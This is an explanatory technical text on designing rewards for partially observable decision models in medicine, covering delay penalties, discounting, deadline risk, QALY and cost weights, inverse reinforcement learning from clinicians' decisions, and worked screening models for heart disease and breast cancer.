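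A POMDP can avoid both errors because its reward can depend on the patient's true state, even though nobody can observe that state. If the designer subtracts 10 for a day's wait with pneumonia and nothing for a day's wait without it, the expected penalty for each patient is 10 times the probability that the patient has pneumonia. Flat penalties are still common. *Inverse Active Sensing* (Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2020) lists models going back to 1959 that weigh wrong answers against a fixed penalty per observation, with no deadline. A hospital time target that counts every patient's minutes equally is also a flat penalty.

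### Charging only the tests

Some designs penalize time only when the policy orders a test. In *ED-Copilot*, Sun, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to choose laboratory tests for emergency patients and to predict which of them would die or need intensive care. The penalty for each group of tests is its average completion time, regardless of whether the patient is stable or in shock. Making the prediction ends the episode and adds no time penalty. The total penalty is the sum of the completion times, as if the laboratory ran the tests one after another. Sun and colleagues point out that when tests run in parallel, the wait is only as long as the slowest one.

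This is a reasonable simplification for a system that only makes predictions and is meant to shorten waits. In a system that also treats, it would favour treating without testing. Suppose the pneumonia drug has to come from another hospital and can't arrive before tomorrow. The scan then causes no delay, because the doctor can do it while waiting for the drug. At 30% risk, scanning loses 4.7 points and treating without a scan loses 7, so the patient should have the scan. A 3-point delay penalty on the scan raises its loss to 7.7, and the policy treats all such patients without a scan, just as it did when the test penalty was too high.

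It is safer to penalize the time until treatment starts, whatever the reason for the delay. The wait for the drug then adds the same penalty with or without the scan, so it no longer affects the choice of whether to scan.

### What a discount factor does to good and bad outcomes

With positive scores such as Allenbrand's, which run from 0 to 100, a discount factor below 1 favours speed, as is usually assumed. At a factor of 0.95, treating a patient with sepsis scores 100 now and 95 one step later. But the score for correctly withholding treatment from a patient without sepsis also drops from 100 to 95, although the wait may have done that patient no harm. A missed case scores 0 whenever it happens. The points lost to delay depend on the size of the score, which need not be related to how fast the disease progresses.

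The effect of a discount factor also depends on the length of a step. A factor of 0.95 per day is mild, but if an engineer switches the simulator from daily to hourly steps without changing the factor, an outcome one day away counts for only 29% of its value.

When the outcomes ahead are losses, discounting rewards delay. An expected loss of 10 points, put off by ten steps at 0.95, counts as

10 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 6

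The patient is no better off, but the policy has improved its total by 4 points. *Reinforcement Learning with Depreciating Assets* (2023) describes this as a general property of discounting, which makes agents prefer good outcomes sooner and bad ones later.

The reason is clearer if we treat the discount factor as a risk. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) explains that discounting by a constant factor is equivalent to assuming a known, constant risk of not surviving to collect the reward. A patient who doesn't survive contributes zero to the total. Zero is the worst possible score on a scale from 0 to 100 but the best in a table of losses, so a model that discounts losses counts a death during the wait as a loss avoided.

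So a change that looks cosmetic can alter who gets tested. Subtracting each pneumonia loss from 100 gives a score of 100 for treating pneumonia, 90 for treating a healthy patient and 0 for missing pneumonia. Without discounting, the best policy stays the same. But if the scan result comes a day later, and the only penalty for the wait is a daily discount factor of 0.95, the two versions lead to different policies. With losses, the testing region runs from 2.1% to 43%, slightly wider than with no discounting. With scores, it runs from 7.6% to 16.4%, so the woman at 5%, who would get a scan under the losses, goes home.

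### How long a policy will stall

A disease that worsens gives the policy some reason to act, but possibly not enough. According to *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026), postponing a loss is better as long as the loss grows more slowly than discounting shrinks it. With a discount factor of 0.95 a day, the loss has to grow by more than 5.3% a day before acting today is better than acting tomorrow. If it grows by 3% a day, an expected loss of 10 becomes 13.4 after ten days, but discounting reduces that to 8.0. If growth never catches up with discounting, the best policy is to postpone the loss forever, which Tannira and Bettencourt liken to runaway debt.

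If a disease speeds up as it progresses, as sepsis can, the policy does eventually act. If the growth rate starts at zero and rises by one percentage point a day, the calculated best time to act under the same discount is about five days in, when the loss has grown by 14%.

A large enough step penalty can stop the stalling. Tannira and Bettencourt work this out for dread, the distress of waiting for something bad, which they model as a cost per unit of time proportional to the loss. Acting at once is best only if that proportion exceeds the discount rate. In the example, each day of delay makes a loss of 10 points look half a point smaller, so the step penalty has to be more than 0.5. For an amputation that is certain to lose 50 points, it has to be more than 2.5. A fixed penalty big enough for minor losses can therefore leave the policy stalling on serious ones.

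Working systems discount costs. *OCMDP* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the cost of observations from the reward at each step and discounts the difference. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, postponing a test by ten steps would reduce its cost to about 60%, and harm from waiting would count only if the rewards in later states reflected it. Qin, van der Schaar and Lee (2023), in *Risk-Averse Active Sensing for Timely Outcome Prediction under Cost Pressure*, minimize the sum of measurement costs and prediction errors, discounted by a factor of 0.99 per visit. They chose this factor to cope with long patient histories. Delaying a test is less attractive in their design because the error accumulates for as long as the prediction is out of date.

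### Charging for the same delay twice

A designer who measures the harm from a day's wait and adds it as a step penalty may still have a discount factor in the code, perhaps as a software default. If scores are positive, the step penalty and the discount factor both penalize the same day's wait.

In the version of the pneumonia table scored out of 100, a daily discount factor of 0.95 takes about 5 points off most outcomes. A step penalty of 5 points with no discounting has nearly the same effect. Its testing region is 7.7% to 15.8%, compared with 7.6% to 16.4% for the discount alone. With both in place, the policy never orders a scan. It treats patients above 9.1% and sends the rest home.

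Allenbrand's worked sepsis figures include the wait in each test's penalty and avoid this mistake by applying no discount. A discount factor of 0.95 would lower the value of ordering lactate alone from 73.2 points to 69.5. Observing the patient without a test is worth 70 points, so a worthwhile test would be skipped.

Using both a discount factor and a step penalty can be right if they represent different harms. For example, the discount factor might represent the risk that patients never come back for their results, while the step penalty represents the illness patients suffer while they wait. The designer has to decide which harm each number represents and check that no harm is counted twice.

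### A risk of deteriorating before the decision

Jarrett and van der Schaar put the harm from delay into the model as an event. At each step the patient may have a complication that ends the diagnostic process, which they call the deadline. Their loss function has three weighted parts:

loss = w(s), if the diagnosis is wrong but in time
  + m(s), if the deadline comes first
  + the sum of c(a) over all the tests ordered

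Here s is the true disease and a is a test. The weight w(s) measures how bad it is to get disease s wrong, m(s) measures how bad it is to run out of time before deciding when the disease is s, and c(a) is the price of the test multiplied by how much the decision-maker minds paying it. The penalties for a wrong decision and for running out of time can therefore both be larger for a lethal disease than for a mild one. In the medical illustration, m(s) is at least as large as w(s), because failing to decide in time is usually no better than deciding wrongly.

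The chance of reaching the deadline during a step, h(s, a), depends on both the disease and the test. The probability that it arrives at step t is

P(deadline at t) = h(s, aₜ) × the product of (1 − h(s, aₖ)) over all earlier steps k

Earlier models with deadlines assumed that the choice of test couldn't affect the risk of a complication. This leaves out cases where an invasive procedure can cause the complication, or where a slow test gives the disease time to cause it.

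The 10-point harm from waiting in the pneumonia example could come from a 10% chance of deteriorating overnight, with a loss of 100 if that happens. Scanning tomorrow then has an expected loss of 2 + 18p, and the testing region runs from 2.4% to 28.6%, almost the same as before. It differs slightly because a patient who has already deteriorated can't also be missed by the scan.

Deadline risk can also change which test is best. Suppose the doctor can do the 90/90 ultrasound on the spot or send the patient for a scan that is right 99% of the time, has the same 1-point penalty, and takes long enough that 20% of patients with pneumonia deteriorate first. The expected loss is 1.1 + 20.7p for the slower scan and 2 + 9p for the ultrasound, where p is the probability of pneumonia. The slower scan is better when p is below 7.7%, because false alarms are then the main problem. Above that, the ultrasound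 is better because more of the waiting patients have pneumonia. For the woman at 5%, the losses are 2.1 for the slower scan and 2.5 for the ultrasound, while for a patient at 30% they are 7.3 and 4.7.

Jarrett and van der Schaar prove a general version of this trade-off. The best policy chooses a test by balancing the information it is likely to deliver before the deadline against the risk of reaching the deadline, weighted by how bad that would be for each disease, and then subtracting the test's cost. A result that arrives after the deadline has no value. In a simulation with three possible diseases, the best policy needed the least certainty to settle on the disease with the heaviest weights. Alaa and van der Schaar (2016), in *Balancing Suspense and Surprise*, had earlier used a similar balance to choose when to test. After each result, their policy sets a date for the next sample by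 weighing what it would learn by waiting against the chance that the adverse event comes first.

This approach needs no discount factor. Designers often include one partly because it guarantees that repeated calculation settles on a single answer. Jarrett and van der Schaar get the same guarantee from the deadline, which is almost certain to arrive eventually if every test carries some risk.

The extra realism requires many estimates. With ten diseases and twelve tests, there are 120 deadline risks, and the model assumes all of them are known. The paper demonstrates the method on simulated decisions and shows how to infer the weights from them. The model also treats the disease as fixed until the deadline, so it assigns no loss to waiting when a patient slowly gets sicker without reaching a crisis. To count that harm, a designer would have to add disease stages and a loss for time spent in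 the worse ones.

### Why staying well is evidence

If pneumonia makes a patient more likely to deteriorate, then a patient who hasn't deteriorated is less likely to have it. Jarrett and van der Schaar build this into the belief update. After test a and result o, the new belief in disease s is

b′(s) = (1 − h(s, a)) Z(o | s, a) b(s) / the sum of the same expression over all diseases

Z is the probability of the result, as in the ordinary update. The new factor, 1 − h, is the chance of getting through the step without deteriorating. It lowers belief in diseases with an above-average risk and raises belief in the others. If the risk is the same for every disease, the factor cancels out and staying well carries no information.

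Among 1,000 patients at 5% risk, 50 have pneumonia. If 10% of those 50 deteriorate each day and nobody else does, then after one day 5 have deteriorated and 45 of the remaining 995 have pneumonia, so the belief falls to 4.5% without any test. A positive scan then raises it to 30%, whereas the ordinary update from 5% would give 32%.

Over ten days the effect is much larger. Only 17 of the 50 are still there, and the belief for a patient who remains well is 1.8%, below the testing region. The average daily risk of deteriorating has fallen too, from 0.5% to 0.18%, because the patients most at risk have left the group. A constant discount factor can't represent this, since it assumes the same risk every day. Tannira and Bettencourt derive the general result that the average discount rate of a group with mixed risks falls with time.

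Observing whether a patient stays well carries no penalty, but the delay does. During those ten days, 33 people with pneumonia deteriorated. The low estimated probability of pneumonia among the remaining patients therefore does not show that the policy did well, and the total must still include the deadline losses.

A wrong deadline risk also distorts the belief. Suppose only 2% of patients with pneumonia deteriorate each day, but the designer enters 10%. After ten days without deterioration, the model's probability of pneumonia is 1.8%, and the patient goes home without a scan. The correct probability is 4.1%, which is high enough to justify one.

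## Surveys and inferred preferences: where the weights come from

The pneumonia example used round penalties of 100 points for a missed case, 10 for an unneeded course of antibiotics and 1 for a scan, but a working system needs numbers that somebody can defend. A chess program can take its reward from the rules of chess, but medicine has no such score. Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup argue in *Reward the Reward Designer* that writing one is the bottleneck in applying reinforcement learning to clinical care. Designers can ask people what they would choose, or they can infer the weights from choices people have already made.

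### Asking people what a state of health is worth

A QALY weight places a state of health on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0. One way to find the weight is the time trade-off, in which an interviewer asks someone to compare ten years of constant breathlessness followed by death with a shorter life in full health. If the person judges eight healthy years to be exactly as good as ten breathless ones, then 10w = 8, and the weight w is 0.8.

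The standard gamble uses risk instead of time. The person chooses between living with the breathlessness for certain and taking an imaginary treatment that cures it with probability p and otherwise kills at once. The interviewer varies p until the person finds the two options equally good. At that point w = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0, so the weight is p.

The same person can easily give 0.8 to one question and 0.9 to the other. Someone who hates gambling with their life demands a high chance of a cure, which makes breathlessness look mild. If they also care little about the last years of life, they give them up readily, which makes it look severe. A drug that cures breathlessness for ten years is worth 1 QALY if the weight is 0.9 and 2 QALYs if it is 0.8, so the choice of question can double the drug's value.

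With weights like these, a designer could rebuild the pneumonia table. If a rash or diarrhoea has a weight of 0.9 and lasts five days, the patient loses the equivalent of half a day of full health. Amoxicillin causes one extra case for every 24 people who take it, so an unneeded course takes away about half an hour of full health on average. If missing pneumonia adds five days of illness at a weight of 0.6 and a one in 1,000 risk of a death that loses 25 QALYs, the average loss is about 11 days, nine of them from the risk of death.

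A missed case is then more than 500 times as bad as an unneeded prescription, and the treatment threshold falls to about 0.2%, so almost everyone with a cough would get antibiotics. The ratio of 10 in the original table makes sense only if an unneeded course does about 27 hours of harm. Nearly all of that harm would have to fall on other people, through antibiotic resistance, so interviews about the patient's own health would not measure it.

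### Turning money into health

A scan also costs money, so the designer needs a price for a QALY. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, or NICE, uses such a price when it decides which medicines England's health service should pay for. NICE now applies a range of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY gained. The range had been £20,000 to £30,000, and no government had changed the core threshold since NICE began work 26 years earlier. *NICE committee decisions and reasoning around acceptable ICERs*, an analysis of the year before the change, dates the confirmation to 1 December 2025 and the start to 1 April 2026. (An ICER is the extra cost of a treatment divided by the extra QALYs it brings.)

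If a medicine costs £12,000 more than the current treatment and adds 0.4 QALYs, it costs an extra £30,000 per QALY. That figure was the top of the old range and is the middle of the new one.

Setting a test penalty requires the opposite conversion, from money to health. At £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, a £100 scan is equivalent to 29 to 44 hours of full health. At £25,000 to £35,000, it is equivalent to 25 to 35 hours. A purely monetary penalty therefore shrinks by 14% to 20%, although neither the scan nor the patients have changed. In the pneumonia example, this would lower the bottom edge of the testing region only from 2.2% to about 2.0%.

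However, a designer shouldn't copy the new range into every project, because even NICE uses more than one value for a year of healthy life. When NICE announced the change, it said that the new range covered only technology appraisals (its reviews of medicines and some other treatments) and that the government had not yet decided about clinical guidelines. For treatments of very rare diseases, NICE uses £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY.

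### Asking doctors about invented patients

Doctors rarely state their weights, but their decision thresholds provide some evidence of them. Ebell, Locatelli and Senn (2015), in *A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds*, showed 200 American and Swiss clinicians a series of short cases online. Each case gave a randomly varied probability of disease, and the clinician chose to rule the disease out, order tests or rule it in. Ebell and colleagues used the answers to estimate the probabilities at which each group started testing and at which it stopped testing and treated.

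| Condition | Test threshold, US and Swiss | Treatment threshold, US and Swiss |
|---|---|---|
| Acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or a threatened one) | 3.8% and 0.7% (p = 0.107) | 76% and 58% (p = 0.005) |
| Influenza | 4.5% and 32% (p < 0.001) | 55% and 68% (p = 0.11) |
| Pneumonia | Higher in the US, but only as a trend | 48% and 64% (p = 0.076) |

Only two of these differences are statistically clear. American doctors wanted more certainty before treating a possible heart attack, and they started testing for influenza at a much lower probability. Chance could easily have produced the gap between 3.8% and 0.7%, even though it looks large. The researchers couldn't interpret the results for the cases about blood clots and urinary infections, perhaps because those cases were poorly worded.

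Kohn's formulas for the edges of the testing region can turn these thresholds into weights. Given a test's accuracy, the two edges fix two unknowns: how bad a missed case is and how large the test penalty is, both measured against an unneeded treatment. The survey estimated the edges but not the accuracy of the test that the doctors had in mind. If we assume one test with equal sensitivity and specificity, the heart attack thresholds give these weights, where an unneeded treatment loses 1 point:

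| Assumed accuracy | Missed case, US | Missed case, Swiss | Test penalty, US | Test penalty, Swiss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.7 | 12.6 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 99% | 5.5 | 33 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The Swiss doctors seem to mind testing much less than the Americans do assuming a 95% test, but slightly more assuming a 99% test. A 90% test doesn't fit the Swiss answers, because the penalty would have to be negative.

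The answers are also only about imaginary patients, for whom someone else has already worked out the probability. Ebell and colleagues suggest that differences between the two healthcare systems may explain the thresholds. An American doctor with an influenza test in the next room may order it at a probability of 4.5% without valuing the patient's health any differently than a Swiss colleague does.

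### Working back from what doctors do

Inferring the weights from records of real decisions avoids the problem of imaginary patients. The general method, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward function under which the recorded decisions would have been the best ones. Jarrett and van der Schaar apply it to diagnosis under the name inverse active sensing, using their loss function with weights for accuracy, speed and cost.

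The investigator supplies the starting probabilities, the accuracy of each test and the risk of deteriorating. The records supply the tests, the results and the final diagnosis. For any candidate set of weights, a program calculates the belief before each decision and the expected loss of each possible action. It then assumes that doctors usually, but not always, choose the best one:

P(action) = exp(−ρ × expected loss) / the sum of the same expression over all actions

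With a large ρ the doctor almost never picks a worse action, and with ρ = 0 the doctor picks at random.

Suppose ρ is 1 and the doctor is deciding about the woman with a 5% chance of pneumonia. If the test penalty is 1, scanning loses 2.45 points, sending her home loses 5 and treating her loses 9.5, so the doctor scans her with a probability of 93%. If the penalty is 5, that probability is 19%. Seeing one such patient scanned therefore multiplies the odds of a penalty of 1, rather than 5, by about five. A patient with an 80% chance of pneumonia would get antibiotics under either penalty, so her record would barely change those odds.

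The product of these probabilities over all recorded decisions measures how well a set of weights fits. The program then takes a random walk through possible weights, moving more readily to sets that fit better. The result is a probability distribution over weights instead of a single set.

Jarrett and van der Schaar tested the method on simulated doctors. In one experiment, a doctor could test for conditions that might complicate surgery, and missing one was three times as bad as a false alarm. The method recovered weights close to the true ones from 300 simulated patients. In another, one hospital secretly favoured one of two tests for the same disease. The method found the bias by comparing 300 of its patients with 1,000 from the rest of the network.

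These results are a minimum check, since the simulated doctors followed the same formula that the method assumes. In a third, harder experiment, the simulated doctor looked only one step ahead while the method assumed full planning, but the method still found which of two diseases the doctor took more seriously. None of the experiments used patient records.

### The death rates implied by screening schedules

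Guidelines are also decisions, and they are published in full. In *A POMDP Approach for Imputing Rewards to Time-Dependent Breast Cancer Screening Policies*, a dissertation at North Carolina State University, Buch (2014) asked how deadly breast cancer would have to be for a given screening schedule to be the best one. Two probabilities, rather than a sum of money, express the implied penalty for a death: the lifetime chance of dying of breast cancer if a mammogram finds it before symptoms, and the chance if it is found later.

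In Buch's model, a woman can have or skip a mammogram every six months, which makes 1,024 possible schedules over five years. For a chosen schedule, a program searches for a pair of death rates under which no other schedule does better. Many pairs usually qualify, so the program picks the one that gives the chosen schedule the largest total advantage over the others. It repeats this for 37 starting beliefs about the woman's health and averages the results.

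Buch reports the implied rates for the schedules that two American bodies recommended at the time. The table gives them for women aged 50 to 54. Its last row adds death rates from patient data, which Buch used only as an input to the model:

| | Found early | Found late |
|---|---|---|
| Implied by a mammogram every two years (US Preventive Services Task Force) | 7.5% | 98.2% |
| Implied by a mammogram every year (American Cancer Society) | 6.8% | 99.0% |
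| Patient data (in situ and invasive cancer) | 11.1% | 45.4% |

The order makes sense, because more frequent screening is easier to justify if early detection saves more lives. But neither body can have believed that a late diagnosis is almost always fatal. The result for never screening is even stranger, with a 100% chance of death if a mammogram finds the cancer early and 0% if it is found late. Buch attributes this to the rule for choosing among the pairs of probabilities that qualify, which pushes both values to the ends of their possible range.

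The model's reward also counts only deaths. A committee might recommend fewer mammograms because of their cost and the distress of false alarms, but the model can reflect these concerns only through altered death rates. The 37 starting beliefs, which all count equally, include an 80% chance that a woman already has cancer.

Buch then put the implied rates back into the model to see which schedule came out best. In the examples reported for annual screening between 40 and 54, one or two mammograms in five years did better than the recommended schedule by less than one in a million. The implied rates therefore hardly distinguish the recommended schedule from a much lighter one. Changing the model's other probabilities by up to 10% made little difference to the rates. This suggests that errors of that size in the data matter little, but it doesn't justify choosing one pair of rates from many.

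### Different rewards, same behaviour

More data would not remove this ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem: even unlimited records of perfectly consistent behaviour cannot separate a reward r from

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)]

Here Φ can be any bounded function of the state, and the last term is its discounted average over the possible next states. The extra term takes away at one step what it adds at another.

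Suppose one doctor has a scan penalty of 1 point, and a second has a penalty of 6 but gets a bonus of 5 for any decision made after a scan. Without discounting, the bonus cancels the extra penalty, and the two doctors make the same decisions for every patient. If a designer learns the second doctor's reward and copies the penalty of 6 into a new system without the bonus, the testing region shrinks to between 7.7% and 15.8%, and the woman at 5% goes home without a scan.

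Jarrett and van der Schaar's loss function has no term for such a bonus, so their method assumes there is none. Fixing the form of the reward in this way gives a usable answer, but the answer depends on the form being right.

Another remedy is to observe the same people in different settings. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 2022 proof shows that if the transition probabilities differ enough between those settings, an inferred reward will carry over to a new one even when the exact reward remains unknown. In medicine, that might mean observing the same doctors in two clinics where patients deteriorate at different rates. This helps only if the doctors have the same aims in both clinics.

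### When the choice doesn't reflect the value

So far the doctor has known the odds and acted on them, but *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) simulated two biased doctors. Half the patients were ill, and each test was right 70% of the time. A correct diagnosis earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 36 and each test lost 1. Given only positive results, an unbiased doctor diagnosed the disease after the third, when its probability was 93%. Both biased doctors diagnosed it after the second, when its probability was 84%. One overrated the evidence, while the other read it correctly but required less of it before making a diagnosis.

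The true ratio of the loss from a wrong diagnosis to the gain from a right one was 3.6. Ordinary reward inference estimated it at 2.7 for the first doctor and 2.6 for the second, with margins of about 0.3. By these estimates, both doctors cared too little about mistakes, and there was no clear difference between them. But the first doctor needs to learn how accurate the test is, and a system trained on the inferred reward would treat that misunderstanding as part of what the doctor values.

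Jarrett and colleagues can separate the reward from the bias by fixing the reward in advance and estimating the bias. But someone then has to supply the reward, which is what the designer wanted to find out. When they applied the method to MRI orders for 1,737 people in a study of Alzheimer's disease, clinicians appeared less over-optimistic with women and with patients over 75. The researchers chose the reward for this analysis, subtracting 1 point for a scan and adding 2.5 for reaching 90% certainty. The Alzheimer's study also scheduled scans under a research protocol, so clinicians may not have chosen many of the "orders".

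Records can also omit what the doctor saw. In an example from *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), doctors always choose treatment A for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B for the rest. If the records leave out blood pressure, ordinary inference may lead to the conclusion that B is better and that the doctors are wrong a quarter of the time.

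Inferred weights can also reflect motives unrelated to the patient. Jarrett and van der Schaar note that financial incentives often skew test ordering. Suppose a fee for each scan matters to a doctor as much as 2 points. If the true penalty is 1 point, the doctor acts as if each scan earned 1 point, and scans every patient whose probability of pneumonia is below 53%, however low it is. A system that learns from these records will order scans in the same pattern, even though it receives no fee. Fear of lawsuits can similarly raise the apparent loss from a missed disease, and a habit of ordering the same blood tests for every patient makes the test penalty look very low.

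Jarrett and van der Schaar reply that their method only describes what doctors in effect prioritize, without claiming that doctors calculate this way or should. This is a good answer for a hospital auditing itself, because the audit should find weights distorted by fees, but it doesn't help a designer who wants a reward to train on.

### Using a range of weights

If several sets of weights fit the evidence, a designer can keep them all and check whether the choice between them matters. The American answers about heart attacks weighted a missed case 3.7 or 5.5 times as heavily as an unneeded treatment, depending on the assumed test. When no test is available, these ratios put the treatment threshold at a 21% or 15% probability of a heart attack. Patients above 21% should get treatment under either ratio, and patients below 15% should not. Only patients between the two thresholds need a closer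 look, because the ratios lead to different decisions for them.

For an American patient at 18%, the choice matters little, because treating loses at most 0.15 points more than the better option and not treating loses at most 0.16 more. Widening the range to include the Swiss answers makes it 3.7 to 33, which puts patients between 3% and 21% in dispute. At 10%, treating could lose up to 0.5 points more than the better option, while not treating could lose up to 2.4 more. A designer who wants to limit the worst possible loss would therefore treat.

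This caution works only if the true weights lie within the range. If every doctor in the records earned a fee for scanning, all the weights in a range inferred from those records would be biased in the same direction. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) recommends treating any reward as an imperfect observation of the real objective and drawing on several sources of evidence. Combining surveys with records fits that advice, since a fee that affects what doctors do may not affect what patients say in an interview.

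### Whose weights count

Patients, clinicians and payers can reasonably disagree. People with a chronic illness often rate their health higher than healthy people imagining the same illness do. Using the patients' weight makes a cure look less valuable and a longer life with the illness look more valuable. For example, if the patients' weight is 0.9 and the public's is 0.7, a year of cure is worth 0.1 QALYs using the patients' weight and 0.3 using the public's. An extra year of life with the illness is worth 0.9 QALYs using the patients' weight and 0.7 using the public's.

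In the pneumonia example, suppose the patient accepts the original losses of 100, 10 and 1. The payer raises the loss from unneeded antibiotics to 30 because of resistance, and the clinician, afraid of a lawsuit, raises the loss from a missed case to 300.

| Whose weights | Send home below | Scan | Treat at once above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 2.2% | 2.2% to 42% | 42% |
| Payer | 4.3% | 4.3% to 70% | 70% |
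| Clinician | 0.7% | 0.7% to 21% | 21% |

The woman at 5% gets a scan under all three sets of weights, so she can be treated without first settling whose weights to use. A patient at 30% would get a scan under the patient's and the payer's weights but immediate antibiotics under the clinician's. The clinician's higher loss protects the clinician, so it should not be included in the reward. Clinicians' knowledge should go into the probabilities, where other people can check it against patient outcomes.

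A patient at 3% is a harder case. By her own weights she should have a scan, but by the payer's she should go home, because a false alarm would lead to antibiotics that may harm other people. She can reasonably decide how to weigh a rash against days of illness, since both fall on her, but she has no special authority over harm to strangers or over money that could pay for someone else's care.

In England, politicians decide the weight on money. NICE's position is that when general taxation funds a health service, the elected government should decide how much to spend. Voters can hold the government to account for that decision, but the resulting price reflects more than what health is worth to patients. NICE says the new thresholds also aim to support the life sciences sector and the wider economy. A designer who uses the threshold to price a scan also builds that industrial policy into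 the reward.

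## Disease models that compute the best screening and treatment policy

Researchers can find the best policy for a chosen reward function without treating any patients, by building a POMDP of one disease from published data and solving it. The hardest probabilities to find are those for how the disease progresses without treatment. Steimle and Denton point out that medical records cover only patients whom doctors have diagnosed and treated. Modellers fill the gap with expert estimates or larger simulations of the disease.

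### Heart disease, with costs from an expert

Hauskrecht and Fraser (1998), in *Modeling treatment of ischemic heart disease with partially observable Markov decision processes*, studied patients whose hearts get too little oxygen, usually because of diseased arteries. They returned to the problem in a longer paper, *Planning treatment of ischemic heart disease with partially observable Markov decision processes* (2000). At each step, the doctor can do nothing, prescribe medication, order a stress test or an angiogram (an X-ray of the arteries), reopen an artery with a balloon, or send the patient for bypass surgery. The doctor can see chest pain and the resting electrocardiogram, but not the state of the arteries.

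The reward subtracts a penalty for the action and a penalty for each part of the patient's next state, such as chest pain or a heart attack. In *Modeling and optimizing patient-management processes with POMDPs*, Hauskrecht describes how an expert set these penalties by filling in a tree of relative weights. The weights compare actions with the patient's condition, then one part of the condition with another, then the levels of each part. Multiplying the weights along a branch gives the penalty for, say, mild chest pain.

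An expert can fill in such a tree without scoring every combination of symptom and procedure. But a mistake near the top affects everything below it. If the weight on the patient's condition is half what it should be, every symptom counts for half as much as it should, and the policy will tend to treat too little.

A cardiologist wrote twelve test cases with follow-up visits, and the model's recommendations matched a cardiologist's about 85% of the time. For a patient with mild to moderate chest pain and a normal resting electrocardiogram, the model ranked a stress test first, and after a positive result it ranked the balloon procedure first. Hauskrecht attributes the disagreements to overly simple patient states. A cardiologist had supplied some of the model's probabilities, so the agreement mostly shows that the model reproduced specialist opinion, and nobody checked whether patients would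 have done better under its recommendations.

If a stress test gave no result, the model used the population's success rate to predict whether a second one would work, but a repeat on the same patient also gave no result. Hauskrecht concludes that modellers shouldn't use population averages to predict how an action will turn out for one individual.

### Mammograms, with a reward in healthy days

*A POMDP Approach to Personalize Mammography Screening Decisions* (Ayer, Alagoz and Stout, 2012) measures everything in QALYs. In its model, a woman has no cancer, non-invasive cancer or invasive cancer, or she is in treatment or dead. The possible actions are to order a mammogram or wait. A woman who finds a lump while waiting gets a mammogram, and a positive mammogram leads to a biopsy. The model takes disease progression from a microsimulation, a program that simulates the lives of many individual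 women.

The reward is the time the woman lives, minus deductions for screening. *A multi-objective constrained partially observable Markov decision process model* (Helmeczi, Kavaklioglu and colleagues, 2022) draws on the same deductions. It subtracts half a day for a mammogram, 14 days for a correct positive result and 28 days for a false alarm. A correct positive result also brings earlier treatment, which the model counts separately as extra life.

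Measured by this reward, the personalized schedules gave more QALYs than existing guidelines, with far fewer mammograms and false alarms. An earlier version, *A Mathematical Model to Optimize Breast Cancer Screening Policy* (2009), gives the risk thresholds for screening. Every six months, a 40-year-old should have a mammogram if her risk of either non-invasive or invasive cancer is above 0.4%. For an 82-year-old, the thresholds are 11.6% for non-invasive cancer and 5.1% for invasive cancer.

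Most of what a mammogram takes from a healthy woman comes from false alarms. Cevik (2016), in *Analysis of Breast Cancer Screening Policies Using Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, puts the false-positive rate at around 10%, so a woman without cancer loses on average

0.5 + 0.1 × 28 = 3.3 days

At a risk of 0.4%, 249 healthy women have a mammogram for each woman with cancer, and together they lose 822 days. Screening at that threshold makes sense if having the mammogram now, instead of waiting, gives the woman with cancer about 2.2 more healthy years. At 5.1%, two months is enough. This calculation is rough because it ignores later mammograms, but it explains why the threshold rises with age, as older women have fewer years to gain.

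The 28-day figure is very uncertain. *Disutility associated with cancer screening programs*, a systematic review, found estimates for a false-positive breast screen ranging from no loss to 0.26 QALYs, or 95 days. If the benefit stays at 2.2 years, the threshold for a 40-year-old is 0.06% with the lowest estimate and 1.2% with the highest. Many women fall between these thresholds, so the policy for an ordinary patient depends on which estimate is used.

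The deduction for a test also affects the next decision, whether to order a biopsy when a radiologist has seen something suspicious. *What Is the Optimal Threshold at Which to Recommend Breast Biopsy?* finds that a 2% chance of cancer is the best threshold for most women between 42 and 75, if the aim is to maximize QALYs. The threshold depended most on age, followed by the deduction for the biopsy. A larger deduction raises the threshold, and more effective treatment lowers it. Radiologists already used 2% as a rule of thumb, but the model's result supports that rule only to the extent that the deduction is realistic.

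*Risk‐based breast cancer follow‐up stratified by age* uses a reward based on life expectancy to plan follow-up for women who have already had breast cancer. If no test comes back positive, its policy schedules four follow-up visits for women in their fifties, three for women of sixty and over, and somewhat more frequent visits for women under fifty.

### Delay against the number of screens

A designer can also leave QALYs out and penalize late detection directly. Ahuja, Zame and van der Schaar, in *DPSCREEN*, a paper from the 2017 NeurIPS machine learning conference, minimize

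(1 − w) × expected number of screens + w × expected cost of delay

The delay runs from the start of the cancer to its detection, and for breast cancer, each month of delay adds the same penalty. The weight w is between 0 and 1, and the formula also discounts later screens. The disease model was estimated from the records of 45,000 women aged 60 to 65.

Ahuja and colleagues adjusted w until the average delay matched that of annual screening and then counted the mammograms, so they did not have to decide what a month of delay is worth.

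| Mammograms per woman per year | Annual screening | New policy | New policy with monthly self-examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year cancer risk below 5% | 1 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Five-year cancer risk above 5% | 1 | 0.72 | 0.43 |

The reported range of 28% to 68% covers all the savings in the table. Better timing alone saves 28% in the high-risk group and 45% in the low-risk group. The larger savings also depend on women examining themselves every month, which the reward does not penalize.

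The reward also barely penalizes false alarms. It subtracts 1 for each screen, whether or not the screen leads to a biopsy, and the model assumes that the full workup never diagnoses cancer in a healthy woman. In the QALY models, false alarms make up most of the harm to healthy women. A policy that ignores them could call for screens at ages when mammograms are least reliable, and the total reward would not reflect the resulting harm.

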